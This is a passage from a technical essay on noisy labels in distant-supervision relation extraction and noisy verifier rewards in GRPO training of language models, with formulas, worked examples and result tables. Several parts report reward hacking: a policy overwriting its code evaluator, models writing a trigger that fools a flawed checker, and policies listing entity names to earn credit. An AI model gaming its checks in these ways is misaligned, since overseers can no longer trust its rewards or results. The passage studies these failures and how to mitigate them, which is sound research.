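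$$p(Y=y, Z=z \mid x) = \frac{1}{N_x}\,\Phi_r(y)\,\Phi_{\text{join}}(y,z,x)\prod_i \Phi_m(z_i,x_i)$$

where $\Phi_r$ reflects how common the relation is, $\Phi_m$ depends on the wording of a single sentence, $\Phi_{\text{join}}$ links the relation to the wording of the sentences that are on, and $N_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A phrase such as "a managing director at" counts towards "founded" only when its sentence is on.

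Training repeatedly changes one or two variables and adjusts the weights if the model prefers the worse of the two combinations. A scoring rule determines which is worse. For a bag of three sentences, the part of the score that concerns the sentences is:

| Sentences that are on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related pair, every sentence should be on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Related pair, at least one should be on | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
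| Unrelated pair, under either rule | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Under the stricter rule, a "managing director" sentence adds a point whenever the pair is a founder pair. Under the weaker rule, it adds nothing if another sentence in the bag is already marked as expressing the relation, but it still subtracts a point in every bag whose pair is unrelated. The phrase's weight should therefore fall over a whole corpus.

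Precision among the top 1,000 predictions rose from 87% to 91%, so errors fell from about 130 to about 90. For "founded", where managing directors had caused problems, precision in the top 100 rose from 45% to 72%. The latent variables alone did not produce this improvement. Riedel and colleagues also trained a model with these variables but the stricter rule, and it did much worse than the ordinary system on the predictions that people judged.

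The two rules are identical for a bag with one sentence, because that sentence must be on. Surdeanu and colleagues report that only 46.4% of the related pairs in this training data have more than one sentence, so the weaker assumption has no direct effect on more than half of the bags. If the only sentence about a founder and his company calls him a director, "director of" still gains weight as a sign of founding.

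### One bag under several methods

Consider a bag for Roger McNamee and Elevation Partners with three sentences, the last of them invented:

- The founding sentence calls Elevation Partners a private equity group "founded by Roger McNamee".
- The director sentence calls him a managing director at the firm.
- The conference sentence reports that he discussed the firm at a conference.

Suppose a partly trained classifier gives these three sentences probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.02 of stating "founded", with the rest on "no relation". Mintz and colleagues would have used all three as evidence of founding, while the model of Riedel and colleagues would probably count only the first.

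MultiR, a system that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2011, gives each sentence its own relation $z_i$, which can also be "no relation". The pair then has every relation that at least one sentence has:

$$y_r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i = r \text{ for some } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If Freebase also listed McNamee as an employee of the firm, the founding sentence could account for the founder label and the director sentence for the employee label. The earlier model allowed only one relation per pair.

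In MIML-RE, Surdeanu and colleagues replaced this fixed rule with a trained classifier for each relation that takes the sentences' labels as input. These classifiers can learn that some relations exclude each other. A version without this ability predicted both that Mexico City is a division of Mexico and that Mexico City contains Mexico, while the full system made only the first, correct prediction.

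MIML-RE alternates between relabelling the sentences and retraining the classifiers. It gives sentence $m$ the label

$$z_m^* = \arg\max_z\; p(z \mid x_m)\prod_r p(y_r \mid z')$$

where $z'$ is the bag's current set of sentence labels with $z$ in position $m$. Suppose the pair-level classifier gives the database's label, "founded", a probability of 0.95 if any sentence has that label and 0.05 if none does. Once the founding sentence has it, the director sentence scores 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 as a statement of founding and 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 as "no relation", so it becomes "no relation". A classifier that relabelled its own training sentences could simply confirm its mistakes. Surdeanu and colleagues therefore split the data into three or five parts and relabelled each part with a classifier trained on the others.

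Later systems used neural networks. In 2015, Zeng and colleagues trained a convolutional network on only the highest-scoring sentence in each bag:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\; p(r \mid x_i), \qquad L = -\log p(r \mid x_{i^*})$$

In the example, the network learns from the founding sentence and ignores the other two. It would also ignore a second good statement if the bag had one. Lin and colleagues avoided this waste in 2016 with selective attention, which keeps every sentence but gives some more weight than others. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Noise*, use a simple form of it:

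$$a_i = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot r)}{\sum_k \exp(x_k \cdot r)}, \qquad s = \sum_i a_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for sentence $i$, $r$ is a learned vector for the relation, and $s$ represents the whole bag. Lin and colleagues compared $x_i$ and $r$ through a learned matrix, but Luo and colleagues found that the plain dot product $x_i \cdot r$ performed similarly. If each sentence's dot product equals the log-odds of its probability above, the founding sentence gets 90% of the weight, the director sentence almost 10% and the conference sentence less than 1%.

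The benefit depends on how many sentences a bag has. MIML-RE's best F1 score was only about one point higher than that of an improved Mintz system on the New York Times data, and three points higher on a second corpus with expert test labels. For New York Times pairs with at least ten sentences, precision at the best F1 was 64.8% for MIML-RE and 43.8% for the improved Mintz system, though MIML-RE's recall was five points lower. MultiR did worse than the Mintz system on these pairs. Only 90 of these pairs had a known relation, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

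### When no sentence in the bag states the fact

Now remove the founding sentence. McNamee did found the firm, so the bag keeps its label, but neither of the remaining sentences supports it. The table shows which sentences each method would treat as evidence of founding:

| Method | Three sentences | Without the founding sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original labelling | All three | Both |
| At least one, MultiR, MIML-RE | Founding | Director |
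| Highest-scoring sentence | Founding | Director |
| Selective attention | 90% founding, 10% director | 95% director, 5% conference |

In MIML-RE, the director sentence now scores 0.285 as a statement of founding and only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 as "no relation". It gets the wrong label even though the sentence classifier gave that label a probability of 0.3. With these numbers, the system would leave the whole bag unlabelled only if the classifier gave every sentence a founding probability below 0.05. Attention cannot reject every sentence in a bag because its weights always add up to 1.

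Roth and Klakow (2013), in *Combining Generative and Discriminative Model Scores for Distant Supervision*, made the forced choice an explicit step of their training algorithm. If every sentence in a bag looks more like "no relation" than like the database's relation, the algorithm picks the sentence with the highest ratio of the relation's probability to that of "no relation", and gives its features more weight as signs of the relation. In the example, the ratios are 0.43 and 0.02, so "a managing director at" gains weight.

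Bags in which no sentence states the labelled fact are common. Gao and colleagues found this for about 31% of the automatically labelled facts they checked. They also found that bag-level methods did not help BERT.

### Groups of rollouts

A GRPO group is rather like a bag, but with several rollouts for one question instead of several sentences for one entity pair. An at-least-one reward could go only to the rollout that seems most likely to make a supported claim, on the assumption that at least one in the group does. A reward based on selective attention could divide the credit among the rollouts according to how plausible they are.

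Gupta and Joshi list ten families of methods for dealing with reward errors, none of which works at the bag level. Their review therefore includes no tested reward version of the expressed-at-least-once model, MultiR, MIML-RE, training on the highest-scoring sentence, or selective attention.

These methods probably would not carry over unchanged. A database entry is evidence from outside the text that a fact is true and that some sentence may state it. A group of rollouts comes with no comparable evidence that any of them is good. On hard questions, many groups contain no right answer, and the method would then have to reward a wrong one. In a group of eight, that wrong answer would get an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven would get −0.38 each.

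Random errors also do more harm when verdicts are used to choose one answer than when they are used as rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) flipped 10% of a checker's verdicts on school maths problems. When the verdicts were used to select among a model's answers, the errors removed 43% of the attainable gain. In two runs that used the verdicts as rewards, the errors caused no measurable loss, probably because training averages over thousands of verdicts.

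### Judging a phrase by the pairs it connects

In 2012, Takamatsu and colleagues instead tried to remove unreliable phrases before training. Roth and Klakow illustrate the problem with Michael Jackson, who was born in Gary, Indiana. Distant supervision labels both "Michael Jackson was born in Gary" and "Michael Jackson moved from Gary" as statements of his birthplace. Across other people, the person-city pairs connected by "was born in" should overlap heavily with those connected by other birthplace phrases, such as "a native of". The overlap should be smaller for "moved from", because many people have moved from cities where they were not born.

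Simple counts can be misleading for rare phrases. Roth and Klakow tested a baseline that scored each phrase by the share of its occurrences that involved a pair with the relation, so any phrase that occurred only once, with a related pair, got a perfect score. One of the baseline's top phrases for the leaders of organisations contained the words "asks the ball whether he and".

They obtained better rankings by combining their at-least-one algorithm with a topic model. This statistical model sorts phrases into those typical of a relation, those typical of one entity pair and those typical of neither. The wording about the Edict of Nantes should be classed as typical of one entity pair. On average, 23% of the baseline's ten highest-ranked answers were correct, compared with 34% for the at-least-one algorithm and 35% for the combination.

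Phrase filtering assumes that a misleading phrase connects mostly unrelated pairs. "Moved from" probably does, but "a managing director at" is harder to catch because many managing directors are also founders. A filter strict enough to remove that phrase would also remove good phrases whose pairs are missing from the database.

The closest tested equivalent for rewards uses the model's internal activations. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. The researchers used contrasting pairs of sentences to find a direction in the activations that tracked this shortcut, then reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high on it. The share of rollouts that exploited the evaluator fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Like a phrase filter, this method requires finding the misleading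 feature first, and the study covered only one exploit.

### Transition matrices

A classifier can also learn from the wrong labels while taking into account how they arise. Luo and colleagues add a transition matrix $T$ to a neural network, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that distant supervision assigns label $j$ to a sentence whose true relation is $i$. If $p$ is the network's prediction of the true relation, the predicted label is

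$$o = T^{\top} p$$

Training compares $o$ with the automatic label. Once training is over, the system drops the matrix and uses $p$.

Suppose there are only two classes, "founded" and "no relation". Distant supervision gives the "founded" label to 90% of sentences that state a founding and to 30% of those that don't:

| True relation | Labelled "founded" | Labelled "no relation" |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 0.9 | 0.1 |
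| No relation | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The network assigns a probability of 0.2 to the director sentence stating a founding. With the matrix, the predicted probability of a "founded" label is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42. The label is much less surprising at 0.42 than at 0.2, so it pushes the network towards "founded" less than a third as strongly. The derivative of the loss with respect to the 0.2 is −1.43 with the matrix and −5 without it.

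If 42% of the sentences with this wording have a "founded" label, a prediction of 0.2 fits the labels perfectly. But so does a prediction of 0.42 with a matrix that contains no errors, and the labels alone can't show which is right. Luo and colleagues deal with this by treating the labels as correct at first and bringing in the matrix gradually. For one example with automatic label $y$, the loss is

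$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log o_y - \alpha \log p_y - \beta\,\mathrm{trace}(T)$$

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, 1.6 in the example, and it is largest when every label is right. The weight α starts at 1, so only $p$ counts at first. Both α and β then shrink, and cutting them by 10% after every five passes through the data usually gave the best results.

A single matrix for the whole corpus would apply the same 30% error rate to the director and conference sentences. Luo and colleagues instead compute a separate matrix from each sentence, so the model can learn that some wordings are mislabeled more often than others. In their tests, a single matrix helped, but separate matrices helped more.

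They also used outside knowledge about the labels in a dataset that links entities to dates. A sentence that names Alphabet and 2 October 2015 is very likely about the company's founding, but one that names Alphabet and only 2015 could be about its financial results. Among models that classified single sentences, the one trained on all the labels together did worst. Adding the matrix brought its results roughly level with those of the model trained only on full dates. The best model used the matrix and trained on full dates first, then added the less reliable labels in stages.

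The next table gives precision on the New York Times data at three levels of recall. Two of the older systems never reached 30% recall.

| System | 10% recall | 20% recall | 30% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintz | 39.9% | 28.6% | 16.8% |
| MultiR | 60.9% | 36.4% | – |
| MIML-RE | 60.8% | 33.8% | – |
| Average of sentences | 58.0% | 51.3% | 42.5% |
| Average with matrix | 58.6% | 52.4% | 43.6% |
| Attention | 61.5% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
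| Attention with matrix | 67.2% | 57.6% | 44.9% |

Attention beat a plain average by three to five points. Adding the matrix to attention raised precision by almost six points at 10% recall but lowered it slightly at 30%. These figures come from held-out evaluation, so a system that had learned to ignore wrong labels could lose points for doing so.

### Correcting a reward for known error rates

A reward of 1 or 0 also has a two-row transition matrix, made up of the false positive rate $\rho^+$, the false negative rate $\rho^-$ and their complements. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived a backward and a forward correction from this matrix in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. El Mansouri and colleagues developed a version of the backward correction.

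The backward correction replaces the observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

whose denominator is J. In the earlier example of an entity reward, the false positive rate was 40% and the false negative rate 10%, so J is 0.5. A reward of 1 becomes 1.2 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.8. Supported rollouts then average 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1, and unsupported ones average 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, just as they would under a perfect check.

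However, the correction makes the rewards vary more. The gap between the two possible rewards has grown from 1 to 2, and with J at 0.1 it would be 10, so a few chance errors in the verdicts could dominate an update.

The forward correction reweights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average, without restoring their size. It needs only the false negative rate. One pair of weights with this property is

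$$w = \begin{cases} \rho^- & \text{if the reward is 1} \\ -(1-\rho^-) & \text{if the reward is 0} \end{cases}$$

With a false negative rate of 10%, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for right rollouts and −J, here −0.5, for wrong ones. The false positive rate affects only how strongly training discourages wrong answers. The two weights always differ by 1, which may be why Cai and colleagues found the forward correction more stable when errors were frequent.

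GRPO's normalisation cancels any constant added to the rewards and any positive factor multiplying them, as it cancelled the weight in E-GRPO, so neither correction has any effect if it is applied before normalisation. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections afterwards. El Mansouri and colleagues either don't divide by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of what it would have been without errors.

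These corrections need estimates of the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions, altered half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted the reward model's mistakes. They also prove a formula for how many examples are enough for a given accuracy. When J is 0.5, about 3,500 right and 3,500 wrong answers are enough to estimate it within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule has rejected, such as 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3.

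### Gains with artificial and real errors

The table shows selected results from El Mansouri and colleagues for training without the standard deviation. The first three rows use artificial random errors, and the others use existing reward models with estimated error rates.

| Model and task | False positives | False negatives | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, school maths | 30% | 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
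| Llama-3.2-1B, school maths | 10% | 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 30% | 40% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school maths | 2% | 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, school maths | 2% | 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, programming | 53% | 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The corrected scores are higher in every row, but the correction may not be working in the way its name suggests. The training objective is a reward term $A$ minus a penalty β$D$ for drifting from the original model. With one pair of rates for all prompts, the correction divides the reward term by J:

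$$\frac{A}{J} - \beta D = \frac{1}{J}\left(A - J\beta D\right)$$

With J at 0.5, this is the same as halving the drift penalty and doubling the size of each update. The second change has little effect with Adam, a common training algorithm, because, as *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* points out, Adam's updates do not depend on the overall scale of the gradient. Much of the gain could therefore come from the weaker penalty. That would also explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% with corrected errors but only 65.7% with perfect rewards and the full penalty. Training on uncorrected rewards with a smaller penalty would test this.

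Another result suggests that the scores vary a good deal between runs. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the correction with ordinary normalisation, which should cancel it exactly. Accuracy still fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with another. They take the drop as evidence that the standard deviation needs adjusting too, but by their own algebra the runs with and without the correction should have scored the same. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points in these two tests, less than that 3.7-point drop.

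Gupta and Joshi report that the forward version of the corrections by Cai and colleagues raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected right answers because of their format. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

These corrections assume random errors, but a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, tested the forward correction with wrong reference answers taken from a Qwen model's incorrect answers to maths questions.

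The forward correction used the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. With half of the labels wrong, neither it nor any of four other modifications of GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels.

Zhu and Kang found the same problem with human errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently help, and with one large model it did significantly worse than ordinary GRPO.

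Suppose a question's label is wrong, and in a group of eight rollouts, two give the right answer, four give the wrong answer in the label, and two give other wrong answers. The four that match the label have an advantage of +1, and the rest, including the two right ones, have −1. Multiplying these advantages by any positive factor still trains the model towards the wrong answer. The factor would have to be negative for this question but positive for correctly labelled ones, and the dataset's average error rate doesn't identify which questions are mislabelled.

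A model can also easily repeat such errors. When every label was wrong, the average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean labels, because the labels were answers the model already tended to give.

Online Label Refinement, a method from *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), tries to identify which individual labels are wrong. The paper calls a wrong label inactive if the policy never gives that answer, so the label never produces a reward, and active if the policy sometimes does. The paper found that early in training, the policy improves at a similar rate on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, but the rates later diverge.

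In *DE-Venus* (2026), the method keeps the original labels during this early period and records the most common answer to each question. It replaces a label only if that answer has stayed the same over recent updates and its share of the rollouts has been rising. A revised version also requires the new answer to do better than the existing label by a set margin.

This is close to the relabelling step in MIML-RE and has the same weakness. If the model's most common answer is the same as the wrong label, the method will confirm that label. Labels like those of Zhu and Kang would therefore be a hard test for it.

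### Errors that a policy can produce at will

The errors of an entity reward don't come from a wrong answer key, but an average correction fails on them for a similar reason. In the running example, the sources support 30% of the rollouts, and the reward depends only on whether a rollout names the reference entities. Dividing the corrected rewards by the standard deviation of a perfect check gives these advantages:

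| Rollout | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Names the entities | +0.90 | +1.96 |
| Does not name them | −1.11 | −2.40 |

The averages are now exactly right, at +1.53 for supported rollouts and −0.65 for unsupported ones. But an unsupported rollout that names the entities has an advantage of +1.96, more than twice what it had before. Because these errors are systematic, the correction could make the policy learn to list names faster. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

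Measuring the rates again during training wouldn't solve the problem. Once every rollout names the entities, J is zero, and the backward correction divides by zero. If the developer keeps using the old rates, every rollout gets the same corrected reward of 1.2, so every advantage is zero. A calibration set like that of El Mansouri and colleagues might not reveal the change, because it consists of altered correct answers rather than the policy's current outputs.

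Luo and colleagues got better results by using a separate matrix for each sentence, and a reward could likewise use a separate error rate for each response, but that rate would have to depend on something other than the names. The birth response and the denial about Schnitzler have the same entity coverage, so any correction calculated from coverage and a fixed pair of error rates gives them the same corrected reward.

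## Corrections that add checked labels or checked claims

To tell the birth response from the denial, a person or program has to read what each one claims. Because this takes a lot of work, researchers in both fields have tried using only a small number of trusted labels or checks, and have found that it matters a great deal which examples receive them.

### A few thousand labels beside two million sentences

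Pershina, Min and colleagues (2014), in *Infusion of Labeled Data into Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction*, had two million sentences with distant labels and about 2,500 hand-labelled sentences covering 41 relations, left over from grading an annual competition in filling knowledge bases. Simply adding the hand labels to the training data of MIML-RE did not raise its best F1 score, even when they were repeated to give them extra weight, because the distant labels still outweighed them.

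Pershina and colleagues then turned the labels into rules called guidelines. A guideline combines the types of the two entities, the grammatical path between them and sometimes a word from the sentence. For example, if two people are the subject and object of "married", they are spouses. The team kept a guideline only if it matched at least three labelled sentences and was right about all of them, which left 99. During training, any sentence that matched exactly one guideline was given that guideline's relation, even if the model had inferred a different one.

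F1 rose from 28.4% to 32.2%. Recall rose from 30.9% to 39.9% with almost no loss of precision, and training took only 3% longer. In the first round the guidelines changed 12,271 sentence labels, nearly five times the number of hand-labelled sentences. In 83% of those changes, "no relation" became a relation. So the guidelines mostly corrected false negatives, which the at-least-one assumption does not address.

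Angeli, Tibshirani and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Distant and Partial Supervision for Relation Extraction*, asked which sentences are worth labelling. They had 1.2 million matched sentences, and at 13 cents each, labels for all of them would have cost about $160,000. They bought 10,000 labels for each of three selections. One was random. The other two relied on disagreement among seven copies of MIML-RE, each trained on a different resampling of the data. The disagreement about a sentence is

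$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{c=1}^{7}\sum_z p_c(z)\,\log\frac{p_c(z)}{\bar{p}(z)}$$

where $p_c(z)$ is the probability that copy $c$ gives to relation $z$, and $\bar{p}(z)$ is the average over the copies. If all seven give "founded" a probability of 0.5, D is zero, although every copy is unsure. It is high when some copies are confident of one relation and others of another.

The table gives F1 scores. In the middle column, MIML-RE started from distant labels as usual. In the right-hand column, it started from a classifier trained on crowd labels.

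| Crowd labels used during training | Usual start | Start from crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 35.4 |
| 10,000 random | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| 10,000 with the most disagreement | 34.1 | 37.0 |
| 10,000 sampled in proportion to disagreement | 33.6 | 37.7 |

The crowd labels hardly helped unless they were also used to initialize MIML-RE. The model relabels its own sentences during training, and Angeli and colleagues think that a poor start leads it into mistakes that later corrections can't fix. Labeling randomly chosen sentences didn't help much with either initialization. The researchers suspect that some crowd labels were wrong for entity pairs with only one sentence, where no other sentence could outweigh the error.

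Selecting sentences by disagreement is better at finding errors where the models are uncertain than systematic errors they have all learned. All seven copies were trained on the same distant labels, so they would probably all treat "a managing director at" as meaning "founded", and the method would then rarely send such sentences to a person.

### More text or more careful labels

Two years earlier, in *Big Data versus the Crowd*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2012) had concluded that a developer should look for more text before paying for labels. They trained simple classifiers on up to 1.8 million news and blog articles, with up to 20,000 crowd labels. Ten times more text significantly improved F1. Ten times more labels did so only when the corpus had at least a million documents, and then by a fifth as much. Without any labels, going from 1,000 documents to the full corpus raised F1 from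 0.124 to 0.201. Adding 20,000 labels to the full corpus raised it to 0.214.

Adding more text takes resources too. The team also used a web corpus of up to 100 million documents, which took 100,000 hours of computer time to process.

They attribute the result to low recall, saying their system failed mostly because it had never seen many of the ways to state a relation. The way they used crowd workers may also have made the labels look less useful than they could be. Workers saw only sentences that distant supervision had labelled positive. They could reject bad matches, and did so for about 46% of the sentences, but they could not add statements the knowledge base had missed. The guidelines of Pershina and colleagues gained most from adding such statements.

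Zhang and colleagues also scored their system against held-out Freebase facts, and on that test more human labels lowered precision. A developer who relied on that test would have concluded that human labels made the system worse.

Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, blamed the labels. They hand-checked samples of labels for relations between people and places, and found a precision of 0.15 for those of Zhang and colleagues and 0.50 for those of Angeli and colleagues. Angeli and colleagues had informally estimated their workers' accuracy at about 75%, but the workers were unusually good at recognising "no relation", which raises accuracy without improving the positive labels.

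Liu and colleagues put new workers through a tutorial that did not let them continue until they had corrected every mistake. Workers then had to pass a short test, and the system kept slipping in questions with known answers. Precision on the sentences from the 2014 experiment rose from 0.50 to 0.77, and the relation extractor improved too:

| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Distant labels only | 0.40 |
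| Plus 10,000 sentences chosen by disagreement, original crowd labels | 0.43 |
| Plus the same sentences, more careful labels | 0.47 |
| Plus 10,000 random sentences, more careful labels | 0.46 |

In this study, more careful labelling raised F1 by four points, while choosing sentences by disagreement raised it by only one. With 20,000 careful labels, F1 reached 0.60. Having one trained worker label each sentence gave better value than taking a majority vote among several.

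This shows that 20,000 labels can help a great deal or very little. It doesn't refute the case for more text, since the two teams tested different relations and different learners. *Crowdsourcing Semantic Label Propagation in Relation Classification* (2018) corrected distant labels with only 2,050 crowd-labelled sentences, by spreading each label to sentences with similar meanings. *Combining Distant and Direct Supervision for Neural Relation Extraction* (2018) used labelled sentences to train the part of a neural network that reads single sentences, alongside the usual training on bags, and reported the best result until then on the New York Times data.

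### One trusted step in ten

Egashira and colleagues tried the equivalent for rewards in their experiments with sums, alternating between a flawed checker and a perfect one. When the perfect checker scored every tenth training step, the runs that had reached a plateau mostly recovered and resembled the delayed ones. The "python" run still collapsed, only slightly more slowly. Preventing that collapse required the perfect checker on every second step.

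The difference may arise because the policy learns nothing from a group with no right rollouts, even when the checker is perfect. If each of four rollouts has a 20% chance of being right, about 59% of groups contain a right answer. If accuracy has fallen to 0.6%, only about 2% do. A trusted step that comes after the policy has switched to fake code therefore has almost no right answers to reinforce.

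Even in the runs that recovered, the models usually learned to write the trigger alongside correct reasoning, and the flawed checker's false positive rate still rose to 100%. At that point the flawed steps reward every rollout equally, so the model learns only from the trusted steps, which number 50 in a run of 500.

An entity reward would probably end up in the same position once the policy named every entity every time. The untrusted steps in the alternating run might have given the policy a head start, or they might have wasted computing time. Finding out would require comparing that run with one that used only the 50 trusted steps, and Egashira and colleagues don't report that comparison.

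### A chosen fifth of the questions

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, made a similar comparison on mathematics questions. They trained models on majority-vote labels but replaced the labels of 20% of the questions with true answers. When they picked that 20% at random, the models did about as well as with no true answers. Training on the random 20% alone worked better, so adding the majority-vote labels for the other 80% made the results worse.

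They then asked which wrong votes do the most damage. For a group of $G$ rollouts, let $A$ be the list of advantages computed from the true answer and $\tilde{A}$ the list computed from the majority vote. The value of buying the true answer is the distance between them:

$$d = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

In the earlier group of eight, two rollouts are right, four share a wrong answer and two give other wrong answers. The majority vote gives the four an advantage of +1 and the rest −1, while the true answer gives the two right rollouts +1.73 and the rest −0.58. The distance between these two sets of advantages is 5.02, close to the maximum of 5.66. If no rollout were right, the true answer would make every advantage zero, and the distance would be only 2.83. Obtaining the true answer would then prevent a bad update but give the policy nothing to learn.

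Wang and colleagues prove that a larger distance lowers the maximum possible agreement in direction between the two updates. In the simplest case, where every rollout's text affects the model equally and independently, the agreement is exactly $1 - d^2/2G$. In the example, the agreement is −0.58, so the majority vote pushes the policy backwards.

Calculating $d$ requires the true answer, so the team's method, CARE, trains two small classifiers on the true answers bought so far. The first estimates whether the majority answer to a question is right, using signals such as the model's internal activations, response length and how the votes are split. CARE keeps the majority label for the questions where it looks most likely to be right. For the others, the second classifier estimates $d$, and CARE buys the true answers where the estimate is highest and drops the remaining questions.

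The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3:

| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for the 20% with the largest $d$ | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, true answers for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

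CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority voting and full labelling. With the smallest model, true answers for 40% of the questions were enough to match full labelling.

CARE beats the runs in the third row even though they chose questions by the real value of $d$, which CARE can only estimate, so better selection can't fully explain its advantage. Those runs kept the majority label for all the remaining questions, while CARE discarded the doubtful ones. Discarding bad rewards seems to have mattered at least as much as choosing which ones to correct. It also shortened each training step by 21%.

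### Proof checks on majority answers

A developer can also use a program to check answers. In *JURY-RL*, a model answers each mathematics question eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Other models translate the question and candidate into a formal statement and look for a proof. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, then determines whether the proof is valid. If it is, the responses with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. The method therefore checks one answer per question instead of every answer.

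When the method finds no proof, the candidate may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed. The method then rewards each of the other answers according to how common it is among them, and adds a small penalty for the candidate. Suppose five rollouts give the candidate, two agree on another answer and one gives a third. With the published constants, each of the two has an advantage of about +1.20, the single one about −2.26 and each of the five about −0.03. So the policy moves towards the runner-up, which nobody has checked. The paper describes the scheme as a penalty on an unproved majority, but in this group the majority's advantage is close to zero.

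These are average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Proof check, nothing if it fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof check, majority vote if it fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
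| Proof check with the runner-up scheme | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

The full method matched training on trusted answers with all three models, which is encouraging but could be partly luck. If the method in the fifth row rewards the majority answer whether the proof succeeds or fails, its reward is the same as in the second row. The scores should then match too, but two in the fifth row are 4.4 and 7.3 points lower. Unless the runs differed in some other way, chance alone can move these averages by several points.

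The proof check also makes mistakes. On the training questions, it had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0%, compared with 75.9% and 96.1% for a language model judge. If 60% of the answers were right, those figures would imply false positive rates of about 24% for the proof check and 46% for the judge. Most of the proof check's errors come from translating the question into a formal statement, and Lean itself hardly ever causes them. A valid proof of the wrong statement doesn't show that the answer to the original question is right.

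### Checking a claim against its source

Few questions about people and places have a formal proof, but a search agent can cite web pages, and the reward in *Chaining the Evidence* requires those pages to support the response. Suppose the question is where the author of the novella *Dream Story* was born. The method splits this into two statements: a person wrote *Dream Story*, and that person was born in a city. If the response names Schnitzler and Vienna, a language model checks whether the page cited for each statement supports it with those names filled in. If the page cited for the birthplace fails this check, the statement about the novella also earns no credit, because it no longer leads to the answer. An entity reward would still credit both names.

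The next table shows the results of applying simpler versions of the test to the Schnitzler responses, for a question that asks only where he was born. The results assume that the checker makes no mistakes and that there are two possible citations: a biography that gives his birthplace and an article about his stories.

| Response | Cited page | Entity coverage | Page supports the claim | Page supports an answer to the question |
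|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Vienna | Biography | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Born in Vienna | Article on his stories | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set a story in Vienna | Article on his stories | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not born in Vienna | Biography | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the mistake BERT made, and a reward that only compared final answers with trusted ones would give it full credit. Checking only for support isn't enough either, since the story response is supported but doesn't answer the question. A policy rewarded only for support could learn to make safe, well-documented statements that don't address the question.

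Entity matching could reduce the number of rollouts that need claim checks. In the running example, 30 of 100 rollouts make a supported claim. The entity reward goes to 27 of those and 28 of the other 70. A developer could give no reward to the 45 rollouts that don't name the entities and check only the 55 that do. If the checker wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 5% of supported ones, the combined reward goes to 85.5% of supported rollouts and 8% of unsupported ones, which raises J from 0.5 to about 0.78.

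This saving comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment, and it would shrink during training as more rollouts name the entities. Once all of them do, every rollout needs a check, but the policy could still learn from the results.

### The checker's own mistakes

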